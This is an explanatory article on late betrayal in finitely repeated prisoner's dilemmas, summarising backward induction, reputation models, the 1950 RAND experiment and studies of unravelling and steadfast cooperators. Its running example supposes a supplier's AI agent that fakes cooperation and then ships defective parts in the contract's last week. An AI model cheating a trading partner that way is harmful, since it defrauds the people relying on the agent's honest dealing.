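# Late betrayal in long cooperative relationships, and how AI agents should anticipate it

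## Why a known ending threatens cooperation

Cooperation tends to break down when partners know or suspect that their relationship will soon end. This is called the endgame problem. Researchers have studied it since 1950, mostly in laboratory games between people. It now also concerns AI agents, which are AI systems that take many steps toward a goal, for example by buying, negotiating or writing software for someone.

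Suppose a manufacturer's AI agent buys components every week from a supplier's AI agent, under a one-year contract that ends on 31 December with no prospect of renewal. In any week, the supplier's agent could cheat by shipping a cheaper, weaker part, and the buyer's agent could cheat by disputing a correct invoice and paying less. For most of the year neither has much reason to, because the other would respond the following week and the remaining trade would suffer. Now suppose fifty-one weeks go well, and the buyer's agent stops testing the parts and starts paying in advance. In the fifty-second week, the supplier's agent has no future orders to lose. Shipping the weak parts then would be a late betrayal, which is defection by a partner after a record of cooperation has earned trust. The buyer is also more exposed than in week one, because that record led its agent to drop its checks.

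### The prisoner's dilemma and backward induction

Game theorists model each week of such a contract as a prisoner's dilemma. Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One play of the game is a round, a series of rounds with the same partner is a match, and the number of rounds in a match is its horizon.

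When two players know that their match will last exactly ten rounds, they can use backward induction, which means working out the best choice in the last round first, then in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Nothing follows round 10, so the players face the one-round game and both defect. They will defect in round 10 whatever happens in round 9, so cooperating in round 9 cannot earn the partner's later cooperation or avoid later punishment, and both defect in round 9 too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1. Each player ends the match with 10 points instead of the 30 that steady cooperation would have given them. The result is the same for a match of a hundred or a thousand rounds.

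Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, state the standard result that always defecting is the game's only subgame-perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each player's plan is a best reply to the other's from every point in the match onward, including points the players never reach. The same reasoning applies to language-model agents if they care only about their own score. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, worked it out for a donation game, in which one agent can give up some of its own score to raise another's by more, and the two will not meet again. With a known number of rounds, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is never to give, even when every agent can see everything the others have done. In their experiments, models built for step-by-step reasoning cooperated when a good reputation brought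 enough later reward and withheld cooperation when no later reward could make up for the loss. Ordinary chat models often kept giving at a net loss to themselves.

Some philosophers doubt that backward induction applies even to ideally rational players. If the players are as rational as the argument assumes, they reach round 10 after nine rounds of mutual defection. A player who reached it after nine rounds of cooperation would have evidence that one of the assumptions was false, and so no clear reason to expect a defection next. Sobel, in *Backward-Induction Arguments* (online 2022), replied that the argument survives if its assumptions are read subjunctively: the players are rational and well informed, and would still be so if they had been cooperating. Sobel also stressed that little of this carries over to ordinary, imperfect players, which greatly limits its use for predicting what real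 partners do.

### Matches with no known last round

The picture changes if nobody knows which round is the last. Suppose that after every round there is a fixed chance δ, the continuation probability, that the match goes on for another round. Suppose also that the partner never forgives: it cooperates until the first defection against it and defects forever after. Game theorists call this strategy the grim trigger. A player who always cooperates against it can expect 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which sums to 3/(1−δ). A player who defects at once gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1−δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

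δ ≥ (5−3)/(5−1) = 1/2.

The numerator is the one-time gain from betrayal. At a continuation probability of one half, a player can expect one more round on average. Defecting now means getting 1 point instead of 3 in that round, and this loss of 2 points cancels the 2 points gained by defecting. At nine tenths, a player can expect nine more rounds on average, so defecting loses 18 points to gain the same 2.

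Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, used different payoffs with the same threshold and had people play against a computer that they knew to be following the grim trigger. They point out that the decision looks identical in every round. A fixed continuation probability means that the expected future is as long in round 40 as in round 1, so a player with good reason to start cooperating never acquires a reason to stop. A known horizon gives the opposite advice against the very same opponent, which is to cooperate until the last round and defect there. In a ten-round match that plan earns 32 points, against 14 for defecting from the start. (People follow neither rule closely; a later section takes up experiments with uncertain endings.)

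The one-half condition assumes a player who cares about average earnings, not risk, and who is certain of the partner's strategy. Without that certainty, the required continuation probability is higher, as Duffy and colleagues note, because a player who cooperates first may meet someone who defects from the start. Two players who each expect the other to defect will also keep defecting at any continuation probability, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. An open end therefore makes cooperation possible for selfish players but does not guarantee it. But even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds permits cooperation, as Neyman proved in *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. Common knowledge means that both players know the number, both know that both know it, and so on.

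### The experiment of 1950

The first people to play the prisoner's dilemma knew when it would end. In January 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, had Armen Alchian of UCLA and John D. Williams of RAND play one hundred rounds. The players could communicate only through their moves. The payoffs favoured Williams. In each round, mutual cooperation gave Alchian half a cent and Williams one cent, while mutual defection gave Alchian nothing and Williams half a cent. A player who defected alone gained at the other's expense.

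Backward induction applies here as it does in ten rounds, and it predicts that Alchian would earn nothing and Williams 50 cents. Unbroken cooperation would have earned them 50 cents and a dollar. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993) reports that they actually earned 40 and 65 cents. Stanford University's course page *The Flood-Dresher Experiment* reports that Alchian cooperated 68 times and Williams 78. Together, the earnings and move counts imply that both cooperated in 60 rounds and both defected in only 14. In the other 26, one of them defected alone, Alchian 18 times and Williams 8.

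Much of the mid-game defection had nothing to do with the end, judging by the comments both men logged as they played. Alchian thought it unfair that Williams earned twice as much from cooperation, and he occasionally defected to make up for it. Williams punished him each time in the next round. "He's crazy. I'll teach him the hard way," Williams wrote, as quoted in the LessWrong post *fairness vs goodness*. The two then cooperated without a break from round 83 to round 98. By then, according to Stanford University, both saw the sense in defecting in round 100, and Alchian worried about starting before Williams did. Alchian defected in round 99 and, by this account, both defected in round 100, though a commenter on the LessWrong post says Williams cooperated in the last round.

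Flood and Dresher took the result as evidence against John Nash's equilibrium theory and in favour of a principle of splitting the difference. Nash disagreed, and Flood printed the objection in the report, *Some Experimental Games* (1958). Nash held that a hundred rounds with one partner are a single large game, not a hundred tests of a small one. Always defecting is still the only true equilibrium, but a pair of unforgiving strategies comes very close to being one, and would be one if the stopping point were indeterminate. Nash thought nobody could reason back through a hundred rounds, so he expected people to play roughly as they would without a fixed end, "with a little flurry of aggressiveness at the end", which describes rounds 83 to 100 rather well.

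The experiment used a single pair of players with lopsided payoffs, and Roth calls it exploratory. He adds that others have since replicated its outcome many times, with players cooperating more than they would in equilibrium but less than they could. Howard Raiffa ran informal trials of the same game at about the same time. Neither "tutored" nor "untutored" subjects followed backward induction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*.

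### Why a selfish player might cooperate, and until when

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that players need not be confused or kind to cooperate when they know when the game will end. They kept the assumption that players are selfish and calculating, but dropped the assumption that players are certain about each other. Suppose there is a small chance that the partner is a conditional cooperator, a player who never defects first and cooperates as long as the other does. A selfish player then risks losing that cooperation by defecting early.

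A simplified version shows the size of the effect. The partner is an unforgiving conditional cooperator with probability p, and otherwise always defects. With k rounds left, the player does not yet know which kind of partner it has. One plan is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, but switch to defection immediately if the partner defects. The alternative is to defect from now on.

Against the conditional cooperator, the patient plan earns 3 points in each of k−1 rounds and 5 in the last. Defecting now earns 5 once and then 1 in each of k−1 rounds. Patience is better by 2(k−1) points. Against the partner who always defects, the patient player gets 0 in the first round instead of 1 and does equally well afterwards, so patience costs 1 point. Weighing the two cases by their probabilities, the patient plan is better when 2(k−1)p > 1−p, which simplifies to

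p > 1/(2k−1).

| Rounds left | Chance of a conditional cooperator above which patience pays |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3% |
| 5 | 11.1% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 2 | 33.3% |
| 1 | never |

With ten rounds to go, a chance of about one in nineteen is enough to make cooperating worthwhile. With two to go, the chance must be one in three. In the last round the formula would require a probability above 1, and defecting is better against either kind of partner. A selfish player will therefore stop cooperating by the last round at the latest, even if the player's opinion of the partner has not changed.

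This illustration is not the equilibrium that Kreps and colleagues analysed, and it leaves out the hardest part of the problem. One round is enough to expose a partner who always defects, but not a selfish partner who can make the same calculation, because that partner will also cooperate early and wait to defect.

In the main model of Kreps and colleagues, the uncertainty is about this sort of partner. In the contract example, the buyer believes the supplier is probably selfish, but allows a small probability p that it can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the buyer's previous move. If a selfish supplier defects early in the year while the buyer is cooperating, it reveals that it is selfish, since a tit-for-tat player would never do so. Backward induction then applies and both sides defect to the end, so the supplier gains at most one round's temptation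 payoff. If it imitates tit-for-tat instead, its return grows with the number of rounds remaining. With enough rounds left, the selfish supplier therefore imitates tit-for-tat with certainty. The buyer can work this out, and has good reason to cooperate too.

The four economists derived from this a maximum number of rounds in which anyone defects. This maximum depends on the payoffs and on p but not on the length of the match, so defection takes up only a small share of the rounds in a long enough match. All of the defection happens near the end in any equilibrium that the players could not both agree to improve on.

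This upper bound is loose, however, as the economists themselves said. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a 10% chance that the partner plays tit-for-tat, the proof rules out defection only while more than 63 rounds remain, so it guarantees nothing about a ten-round match. In their numerical example, the bound allows defection in any of the last ten rounds against a partner certain to play tit-for-tat, although a rational player would defect only in the last round.

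Cooperation can continue even after one partner learns that the other is selfish. Suppose the buyer learns for certain that the supplier is selfish, but the supplier is not sure that the buyer knows. The supplier will keep imitating tit-for-tat to try to deceive the buyer, and the buyer will act deceived, because the pretence benefits both of them until near the end. Kreps and colleagues extend this argument to further layers of doubt about who knows what. Only common knowledge that the supplier is selfish makes the cooperation collapse completely.

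Cooperation is less certain in a variant where each side suspects that the other may simply enjoy mutual cooperation. If both sides have this suspicion, cooperation can last until the final few rounds, but the variant also has equilibria in which no lasting cooperation develops. If only one side has it, both defect throughout.

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Andreoni and Miller, 1993) tested the theory directly by giving subjects a known probability of facing a computer that played tit-for-tat. According to Duffy and colleagues, cooperation increased with that probability, as one would expect if people cooperate partly out of calculation. This does not exclude other motives. Embrey and colleagues list rival explanations, including that players are content to come close to the best possible score, look only a few rounds ahead, or care about fairness or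 the other player's earnings. The 1982 theory explains the endgame effect especially well, which is the sharp fall in cooperation in the last rounds of a match. It is less clear about what happens when the same people play match after match and come to expect that fall. If the partner is going to defect in round 10, a player who starts defecting in round 9 earns 30 points over the match, compared with 28 for a player who waits until round 10. Experienced players do tend to defect earlier, a pattern called unravelling.

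### Strategic and sincere cooperation

A long run of good behaviour can come from either strategic or sincere cooperation. Strategic partners cooperate only while it brings future benefits, whereas sincere partners continue even when no such benefits remain. Both kinds exist among people. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) found that about 40% of their players persistently declined to defect first, even when this lowered their own payoff, while most of the rest cooperated only as long as it seemed to serve them.

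A record of cooperation may reveal little about whether a partner is sincere or strategic. Suppose the buyer in the contract initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the supplier is sincere and a 70% chance that it is strategic and will cheat in the final week. Both kinds of supplier deliver good parts every week before the last, so those deliveries are no evidence for either, and the buyer should enter the final week still thinking the chance of sincerity is 30%. Kreps and colleagues prove that in their model, until the end is fairly near, the doubtful player "infers nothing" from the partner's cooperation, because a selfish partner would have cooperated too. Closer to the end, a selfish partner may begin to defect, so continued cooperation gives some evidence that the partner is not selfish, but few rounds remain in which to use it.

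Fifty-one good deliveries show that the supplier doesn't cheat at every opportunity and isn't too short-sighted to wait for the end of the contract, but the buyer still can't tell from them whether the fifty-second and last delivery will be good. To judge that, the buyer needs other evidence, such as how the supplier behaved in the last week of earlier contracts with other customers.

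## Thirty matches in a row: defection moves earlier

People who play many matches in a row, each with a new partner, can learn from how earlier matches ended. If they learn to defect just before their partners usually do, cooperation should break down earlier and earlier. Experimenters disagreed for decades about whether this happens. Embrey and colleagues tried to settle the question by reanalysing the raw data from earlier experiments and running a new one with up to thirty matches per player.

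### Two experiments with opposite results

For *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames* (1986), Selten and Stoecker had 35 first-year economics and business students in Bielefeld play 25 matches of ten rounds. In each round, mutual cooperation paid both players 60 pfennigs and mutual defection paid both 10, while a lone defector got 145 and the cooperator lost 50. The students sat in separate rooms, gave their choices over an intercom and wrote down their reasons for each choice. They first learned to cooperate, and only later learned to defect near the end of a match. In the first five matches, 18% of pairs cooperated steadily and then defected to the end, compared with 96% in the last five.

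Once this pattern had set in, defection began to move earlier. The average round in which students intended to defect first fell from 9.2 in match 13 to 7.4 in match 25. The experimenters had divided the students into six groups, and defection moved earlier in all of them, but at very different speeds. By the last match the group averages ranged from 5.5 to 9.0.

Andreoni and Miller found the opposite: players first defected later as they gained experience. In one treatment, fourteen people played twenty ten-round matches against each other. The average round of first defection rose from 1.5 in the first match to 5.5 in the last, and first-round cooperation rose from 36% to 86%. First defection also moved later in a treatment where players had a 50% chance of facing a computer that played tit-for-tat.

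The two teams measured different things. Selten and Stoecker used only matches in which the pair had cooperated for at least four rounds in a row. When one student defected first, they took the round in which the other had planned to defect from the written reasons or, in 114 of 621 cases, estimated it. Andreoni and Miller counted the first actual defection in every match, including matches in which cooperation never started. Embrey and colleagues object that Selten and Stoecker's average covers a slightly different set of students in each match, so changes in the sample could have produced part of the fall. These changes probably produced little of it, because at least 16 of the 18 pairs qualified in every match from the thirteenth on.

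### Five earlier experiments reanalysed

Embrey and colleagues found seven published experiments in which people played a prisoner's dilemma of known length more than once, and obtained the data for five. These five covered 340 subjects in 15 sessions, with games of two, four, eight and ten rounds. The effect of experience seemed to depend on the length of the game. Between the first match and the last, average cooperation rose in all the ten-round games and fell in all the two-round and four-round games. In the eight-round games, it rose with some payoffs but not others.

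The five experiments are weak evidence that people learn to cooperate in long matches and to defect in short ones. They differed in much besides match length, and only two gave players as many as twenty matches. The payoffs also varied so little that cooperating was nearly always safer in longer matches, which made it hard to tell whether length itself mattered.

### A measure of how risky cooperation is

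In the new experiment, Embrey and colleagues recruited 212 undergraduates at New York University and gave each of them one of four games, which combined either easy or difficult payoffs with either four or eight rounds per match. Everyone knew the number of rounds. A computer paired the players at random for each new match, without telling them whom they had met before. Sessions lasted 20 or 30 matches.

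Both sets of payoffs gave each player 51 points for mutual cooperation and 39 for mutual defection. With the easy payoffs, a lone defector got 63 points and the cooperator 22. With the difficult payoffs, the defector got 87 and the cooperator 5. The difficult payoffs therefore made it more tempting to defect and riskier to cooperate.

To compare such games, Embrey and colleagues rescale the payoffs so that mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1. The extra gain from defecting on a cooperator is then g, and the loss from cooperating with a defector is l. Both are multiples of the 12 points that separate mutual cooperation from mutual defection. The easy game has g = 1 and l = 1.42, and the difficult game has g = 3 and l = 2.83. (The text of the paper has 2.5 for the difficult game's g, but the payoffs and the paper's own tables give 3.)

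Now suppose a player considers only two plans for a match of H rounds, the grim trigger and constant defection, and believes that the partner uses the grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects. The grim trigger then earns H with probability p and loses l with probability 1−p. Constant defection earns 1 + g with probability p and otherwise nothing. The plans are equally good when pH − (1−p)l = p(1+g), which gives

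p = l / ((H−1) + l − g).

The risk measure, which Embrey and colleagues call the size of the basin of attraction of always defecting, is how confident a player must be that the partner is a conditional cooperator before cooperation is worth trying. A value near 0 means that a slim chance is enough. Lengthening the match lowers the measure because it adds rounds of mutual cooperation, while a player who uses the grim trigger can still lose only one round to a defector.

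The measure equals the points lost by trying to cooperate with a constant defector, divided by the sum of that loss and the points gained by cooperating with a conditional cooperator.

| Game | Gain with a conditional cooperator | Loss with a constant defector | Risk measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 0 | 34 | 1.00 |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 48 | 34 | 0.41 |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 24 | 17 | 0.41 |
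| Easy, 8 rounds | 72 | 17 | 0.19 |

In the difficult four-round game, a player facing the grim trigger earns 204 points whether they cooperate or defect throughout, so cooperating offers no gain to offset its risk. The measure is 17/41 for both the easy four-round game and the difficult eight-round game, as the experimenters intended.

The measure leaves out the more profitable plan of defecting only in the last round. It is useful for predicting who will start by cooperating, not for deciding when to stop. It did that fairly well, as the percentages of cooperative choices in the new experiment show:

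| Game | First round, matches 1–15 | First round, matches 16–30 | Last round, matches 1–15 | Last round, matches 16–30 | All rounds, matches 1–15 | All rounds, matches 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 29.1 | 19.5 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 15.4 | 9.0 |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 49.3 | 57.1 | 7.9 | 4.0 | 34.6 | 33.2 |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 49.0 | 45.2 | 10.4 | 3.8 | 28.0 | 21.2 |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 79.7 | 88.2 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 60.1 | 55.2 |

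### Long matches and limited reasoning

Many researchers had assumed that people cooperate more in long matches because they cannot reason back through so many rounds. Someone who can think two or three steps ahead might be able to reason back to the start of a four-round match but not an eight-round one. On this view, the difficult eight-round game should start with more cooperation than the easy four-round game.

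In the first fifteen matches, however, first-round cooperation was almost identical in the two games, at 49.3% and 49.0%. Players seem to have weighed what cooperation could earn them against what it put at risk. A longer match improves that trade-off, which is enough reason to cooperate more, even for a player who can reason back from the last round but doubts that the partner will do so. The earlier experiments also fit this account. In a regression on their first-round choices, each extra round was associated with about 3 percentage points more cooperation. When Embrey and colleagues added the risk measure, the association fell to about 1 point and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

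In matches 16 to 30, however, first-round cooperation was 57.1% in the difficult eight-round game and 45.2% in the easy four-round game. The difference is not statistically significant, but it is in the direction the older explanation predicts, and with only three sessions per game the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of that size. So the experiment counts against limited reasoning as the only, or even the main, reason long horizons help, but it does not show that limited reasoning plays no part.

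### How averages hide unravelling

Over the thirty matches of the easy eight-round game, players cooperated increasingly often in the first round and less often in the last. Average cooperation across all rounds rose from 48% in match 1 to 61% in match 8, then fell to 52% in match 30. An experimenter who had stopped after eight matches would have reported that experience makes people more cooperative.

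Embrey and colleagues attribute this to the gradual spread of threshold strategies. A player with threshold m cooperates until round m or until either player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects for the rest of the match. A player who always defects has a threshold of 1, and a player who never defects first has a threshold beyond the last round.

Few players start out this consistently. Some defect early for no clear reason and then try to restore cooperation, and others keep cooperating after a partner has defected. In the earlier experiments, 52% of play fitted a threshold strategy in the first match and 79% in the last. In the new experiment, the share rose from 60% to 85%. It increased in every game for which Embrey and colleagues could calculate it.

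A player who means to defect from round 5 in every match might slip in four of the first ten matches and defect in round 2 instead. The average round of first defection in those ten matches is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8. When the slips stop, the average rises to 5, so the player seems more cooperative although the plan has not changed. The average would have risen even if the player had meanwhile moved the planned defection up to round 4.

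In the easy eight-round game, pairs who both cooperated in round 1 defected earlier as they gained experience. The round in which their cooperation was most likely to break down moved one round earlier for every ten matches played. This shift did not show up in the overall average round of first defection, which was 5.3 in both halves of the experiment. Cooperation soon declined in the last round, and the decline then spread to earlier rounds. Cooperation in round 7 rose briefly before falling, and cooperation in round 6 rose for longer before it began to fall.

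This largely resolves the older disagreement. Selten and Stoecker followed the plans of players who had already learned to cooperate, so they saw unravelling. Andreoni and Miller also counted the early slips, and their average rose as these became rarer. When Embrey and colleagues broke down Andreoni and Miller's data by round, they found the same sequence as in their own experiment, with cooperation falling in the last round while it was still rising in earlier ones.

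### One round before the partner

The best reply to a partner who will defect from round m is to defect from round m−1. Suppose a partner in the easy eight-round game has a threshold of 8. A player who defects from round 7 collects 51 points six times, then 63, then 39, for a total of 408. Waiting until round 8 earns 396, because both players then defect in the last round and the player never collects the 63 points. Cooperating in all eight rounds earns 379. Defecting from round 6 also earns 396, because it replaces a round of mutual cooperation with one of mutual defection. If enough players reply in this way, the typical threshold becomes 7, the best reply becomes 6, and the unravelling continues.

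The difficult payoffs give players a stronger incentive to defect first. A player still loses 12 points for each round they defect too early, but loses 36 points instead of 12 for defecting in the same round as the partner, and 70 instead of 29 for letting the partner defect first. A player who is unsure of the partner's threshold should therefore err further on the early side.

Thresholds can also move later. A player who always defects in round 5 and finds partners still cooperating may decide to wait longer next time. Unravelling is slow partly because some players are learning to defect later while others are learning to defect earlier. It might be faster if people thought further ahead. In an experiment by Kagel and McGee that Embrey and colleagues review, teams of two tried to defect one round before their opponents but did not consider that their opponents might be planning the same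 thing.

People also expect slightly too much cooperation near the end. Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2021), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, asked players in eight-round matches how likely their partner was to cooperate in each round. After seven rounds of unbroken mutual cooperation, players put the chance of an eighth below 60%, so they recognized that a partner who had always cooperated might defect at the end. But they were still too optimistic about the last few rounds. For about 80% of players, the best reply to what they believed involved more cooperation than the best reply to what others actually did. As long as players overestimate how much their partners will cooperate, they have less reason to defect earlier.

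### A thousand simulated matches

Thirty matches were too few to show where unravelling ends, so Embrey and colleagues modelled how each subject learned and simulated 100,000 sessions of each game. A simulated player has beliefs about which strategy the next partner will use. The possibilities are every threshold strategy, tit-for-tat, and a version of tit-for-tat that starts by defecting. After each match, the player gives more weight to the strategy that best fits what the partner did. The player then tends to choose the strategy with the highest expected payoff, but makes mistakes in both choosing a strategy and carrying it out.

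In three of the four games, cooperation soon fell below 10%. It lasted far longer in the easy eight-round game, where first-round cooperation could stay above 80% even after players had a lot of experience. Some cooperation remained in that game after 1,000 matches, mostly in the early rounds, with rates of 20% in round 4, 9% in round 5 and 1% in round 8. The remaining cooperation was still slowly declining.

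The payoffs explain most of this difference. When the simulated players from the easy eight-round game faced the difficult payoffs, with their beliefs and habits of learning unchanged, their cooperation fell below 10% in fewer than 50 matches. With the easy payoffs, players lose little by defecting a round or two later than is best, so they learn slowly. The best threshold against the other players under these payoffs was 7 or 8 in the first match and 5 or 6 in the last. With the difficult payoffs and eight rounds, the best strategy was to defect from the start in both the first and last matches.

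Kind or principled players slowed the shift toward earlier defection only a little. Andreoni and Miller had concluded that a significant number of people are altruistic, because some of their subjects kept cooperating through 200 single-round games with changing partners. When Embrey and colleagues removed the most cooperative subjects from their simulations, cooperation unravelled only slightly faster.

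Simulating 1,000 matches from data on 30 is a long extrapolation, and Embrey and colleagues do not rule out that cooperation would eventually settle above zero. Selten and Stoecker had good reason to leave the same question open. In their simpler model, a player may move the planned defection one round earlier after a partner defects first or in the same round, and one round later after defecting before the partner. They applied the model to a very large population in which players had a 10% chance of moving earlier after a tie and a 40% chance of moving later after defecting first. When players moved earlier 26.4% of the time after a partner defected before them, nearly everyone ended up defecting in the last three rounds, but at 26.5%, nearly everyone ended up defecting in the first three. A difference in behaviour far too small to detect in 35 students could therefore determine whether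 cooperation survived.

For a small group, their model predicts that cooperation eventually disappears, though perhaps very slowly. This prediction assumes that every player will sometimes start defecting in an earlier round, but three of their students refused on principle ever to defect first.

### Partners who have seen many endings

An AI agent should expect a partner with more experience in such matches to defect earlier. In the one-year contract, a supplier's agent that has completed dozens of similar contracts may start shipping weak parts well before the fifty-second week, especially if its earlier customers were also experienced. The players in these experiments changed partners after every match, so they learned about endings from earlier partners.

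If the buyer's agent has records of earlier contracts, it should separate those in which cooperation took hold from those that failed at the start. If it pools them, the average date of first defection may get later because fewer contracts fail in the first weeks, even though established suppliers are defecting earlier each year. The agent should also compare the supplier's gain from one bad delivery with the value of the remaining trade, since unravelling was much faster with the difficult payoffs. It is harder to predict how many weeks earlier a betrayal will come. The participants in New York played the same game up to thirty times in about an hour and a half, while a supplier whose contracts vary in length and value has a less regular pattern to learn from.

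## Twenty days of play: a minority keeps cooperation alive

Embrey and colleagues observed people for only thirty matches and had to simulate later play. Mao and colleagues brought the same people back every weekday for almost a month to see whether unravelling would continue to the first round. It stopped after about a week, apparently because a large minority of players would not defect first.

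### Up to four hundred matches each

The experiment ran from 4 to 31 August 2015 with 113 workers recruited from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each day the players played twenty ten-round matches online at a fixed time, in two separate groups. Partners were anonymous and changed at random after every match. Ninety-four players completed at least 18 of the 20 days, playing an average of 375 matches each. The data set contains 374,251 decisions.

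In each round, players earned 5 points each if both cooperated and 3 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 7 and the cooperator 1. On Embrey and colleagues' scale, g and l are both 1. Over ten rounds, this gives a risk measure of 1/9, or 0.11, compared with 0.19 for their easy eight-round game. Cooperation was therefore less risky here than in any of the New York games.

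On the first day, more than 80% of players cooperated in round 1, whereas 40% to 60% is usual in such experiments. Cooperation in rounds 9 and 10 fell during that day and for several days afterwards, then declined much more slowly. To find out when play settled, Mao and colleagues compared the rounds of first defection on each day with those on the day before. The differences were statistically significant up to day 7 but not after that. Overall cooperation stayed above 84% throughout.

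Part of this stability came from the breaks between sessions. Players drifted slightly towards earlier defection within a day, but cooperation recovered the next day. Cooperation in the first match of a day was higher than in the last match of the day before, by 17.2 percentage points in round 9 and 13.6 in round 10. Nobody has explained this overnight recovery. An AI agent that trades around the clock with a complete memory might not recover this way, so cooperation could settle at a lower level.

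### Who refused to defect first

In 15% to 20% of matches, neither player ever defected. Both players in such a match must be willing to cooperate to the end. If a share s of the population is willing and pairing is random, both players will be willing in s² of the matches, so 15% to 20% of matches corresponds to a share between 39% and 45%.

Individual records show that mostly the same people cooperated from match to match. The 16% figure alone could not establish this, because it would also result if every player had a 40% chance, before each match, of deciding never to defect first. Mao and colleagues matched each player's choices to one of eleven strategies: ten threshold strategies, and cooperating for as long as the partner does. By day 7, these strategies accounted for more than 99% of play. From then on, in at least 80% of their matches, 36 of the 94 players cooperated for as long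 as their partner did. Most of the other 58 had started out the same way, but switched to defecting from round 10, then from round 9, and in some cases from round 8 or 7.

Mao and colleagues call the 36 "resilient cooperators". Once a partner defected, these players stopped cooperating for the rest of the match, but they did not take revenge on the next partner. In a survey at the end, 38 players said they had deliberately followed this policy even after others had exploited them, and 33 of these were among the 36.

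A single day of play would have made steadfast cooperators seem more common, because some players who at first seemed steadfast gave up after several days. One complained of being "cheated over and over again in the final rounds" and began defecting in round 10, then in round 9 and finally in round 8.

Some of the 36 may not have been sincere cooperators. Some said they cared about the other player's earnings, and others mentioned fairness or guilt, but some cooperated for the strategic reason that they thought it was in their own interest in such a long experiment. Everyone knew how long the experiment would last, so players with this motive should have started defecting at the end. Play on day 20 did not differ significantly from play on day 19, which suggests that few did, although comparing whole days could miss a change in the last match or two.

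### What steadfast players pay

Steadfast players earned about as much as the others on the first day and significantly less on every later day. The table shows why, giving a player's total payoff for a ten-round match depending on when each side plans to defect. Once either side defects, both defect in every remaining round.

| Player's plan | Partner never defects first | Partner defects from round 10 | Partner defects from round 9 | Partner defects from round 8 |
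|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never defect first | 50 | 46 | 44 | 42 |
| Defect from round 10 | 52 | 48 | 44 | 42 |
| Defect from round 9 | 50 | 50 | 46 | 42 |
| Defect from round 8 | 48 | 48 | 48 | 44 |

A steadfast player never scores more than someone who waits until round 10 to defect, and scores 2 points less when the partner is also willing to cooperate through round 9. The loss is small because the payoffs are mild, with a betrayed player getting 1 point in that round instead of the 3 from mutual defection. With the difficult payoffs in New York, the same player would get 5 points instead of 39.

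### Why unravelling stops

When nobody is steadfast, a player always does better by defecting one round before everyone else. But suppose 40% of players are steadfast and the rest defect from round 8. A player who defects from round 7 earns 46 points against anyone. A player who waits until round 10 earns 52 against a steadfast partner and 42 against the others, which also averages 46. If the rest defect from round 7, waiting until round 10 earns 44.8 on average, while defecting from round 6 earns 44. Once the rest defect before round 8, selfish players do better by waiting in case their partner is steadfast than by trying to defect before everyone else.

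A smaller share of steadfast players moves this turning point to an earlier round. In the extreme case, all the selfish players defect from round 1. A player who waits until round 10 then earns 52 points against a steadfast partner and 28 against a selfish one, while a player who defects at once earns 34 and 30. Waiting is better when

52s + 28(1−s) > 34s + 30(1−s),

which simplifies to s > 10%.

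Mao and colleagues arrived at about the same figure by simulation. Their model has 100 players, some of whom are permanently steadfast. The rest count the strategies their past partners used, work out what each threshold strategy would earn against that mix, and usually choose one of the better ones. With no steadfast players, defection crept earlier over 400 matches until it reached round 1. With 40% steadfast players, play settled after 100 to 150 matches, or five to eight days of the experiment. Round 9 was then the most common threshold, much as it was among the real players, and cooperation in the last three rounds held steady for 4,000 matches. When the steadfast share was below about 10%, cooperation unravelled completely. Above that level, selfish players waited longer to defect as the share grew.

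The model makes learning easier than it is in practice. Its players learn their partner's whole strategy, but a real player who defects in round 8 never sees whether the partner would have cooperated in round 10. That player could keep underestimating how many people are steadfast. The model also assumes that steadfast players never give up, however often others exploit them.

This last assumption largely explains why the simulations in New York turned out differently, with cooperation declining whether or not the most cooperative subjects were included. To identify those subjects, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated each subject playing 300 matches against a partner who always defected. About 40% of the simulated subjects learned to defect every time, and the rest still cooperated occasionally. But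 the model assumes that all players want points, so it can represent someone who cooperates on principle only as a slow learner, a person with strong initial beliefs or one who makes many mistakes. Thirty matches are too few to show whether such a person will eventually give in. The month-long experiment is better evidence, because 36 people held out for about 375 matches each.

### Would it happen elsewhere?

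The players were willing to return to the same task for a month, and Mao and colleagues suspect that Mechanical Turk workers may have become more cooperative than typical subjects. Dropouts probably did not distort the result much, since only one of the 19 had an unusual rate of cooperation and most blamed forgetfulness or outside circumstances.

The mild payoffs matter more. For a match of H rounds, the calculation that gave 10% becomes

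s > l / (H − 1 + l).

With the difficult payoffs from New York, where l is 2.83, the required share is 24% in a ten-round match and 49% in a four-round match. Steadfast players also lose more under harsher payoffs, so a population could need more of them when fewer people may be willing to play that way. Mao and colleagues leave open how the number of steadfast players depends on the payoffs and the length of the match.

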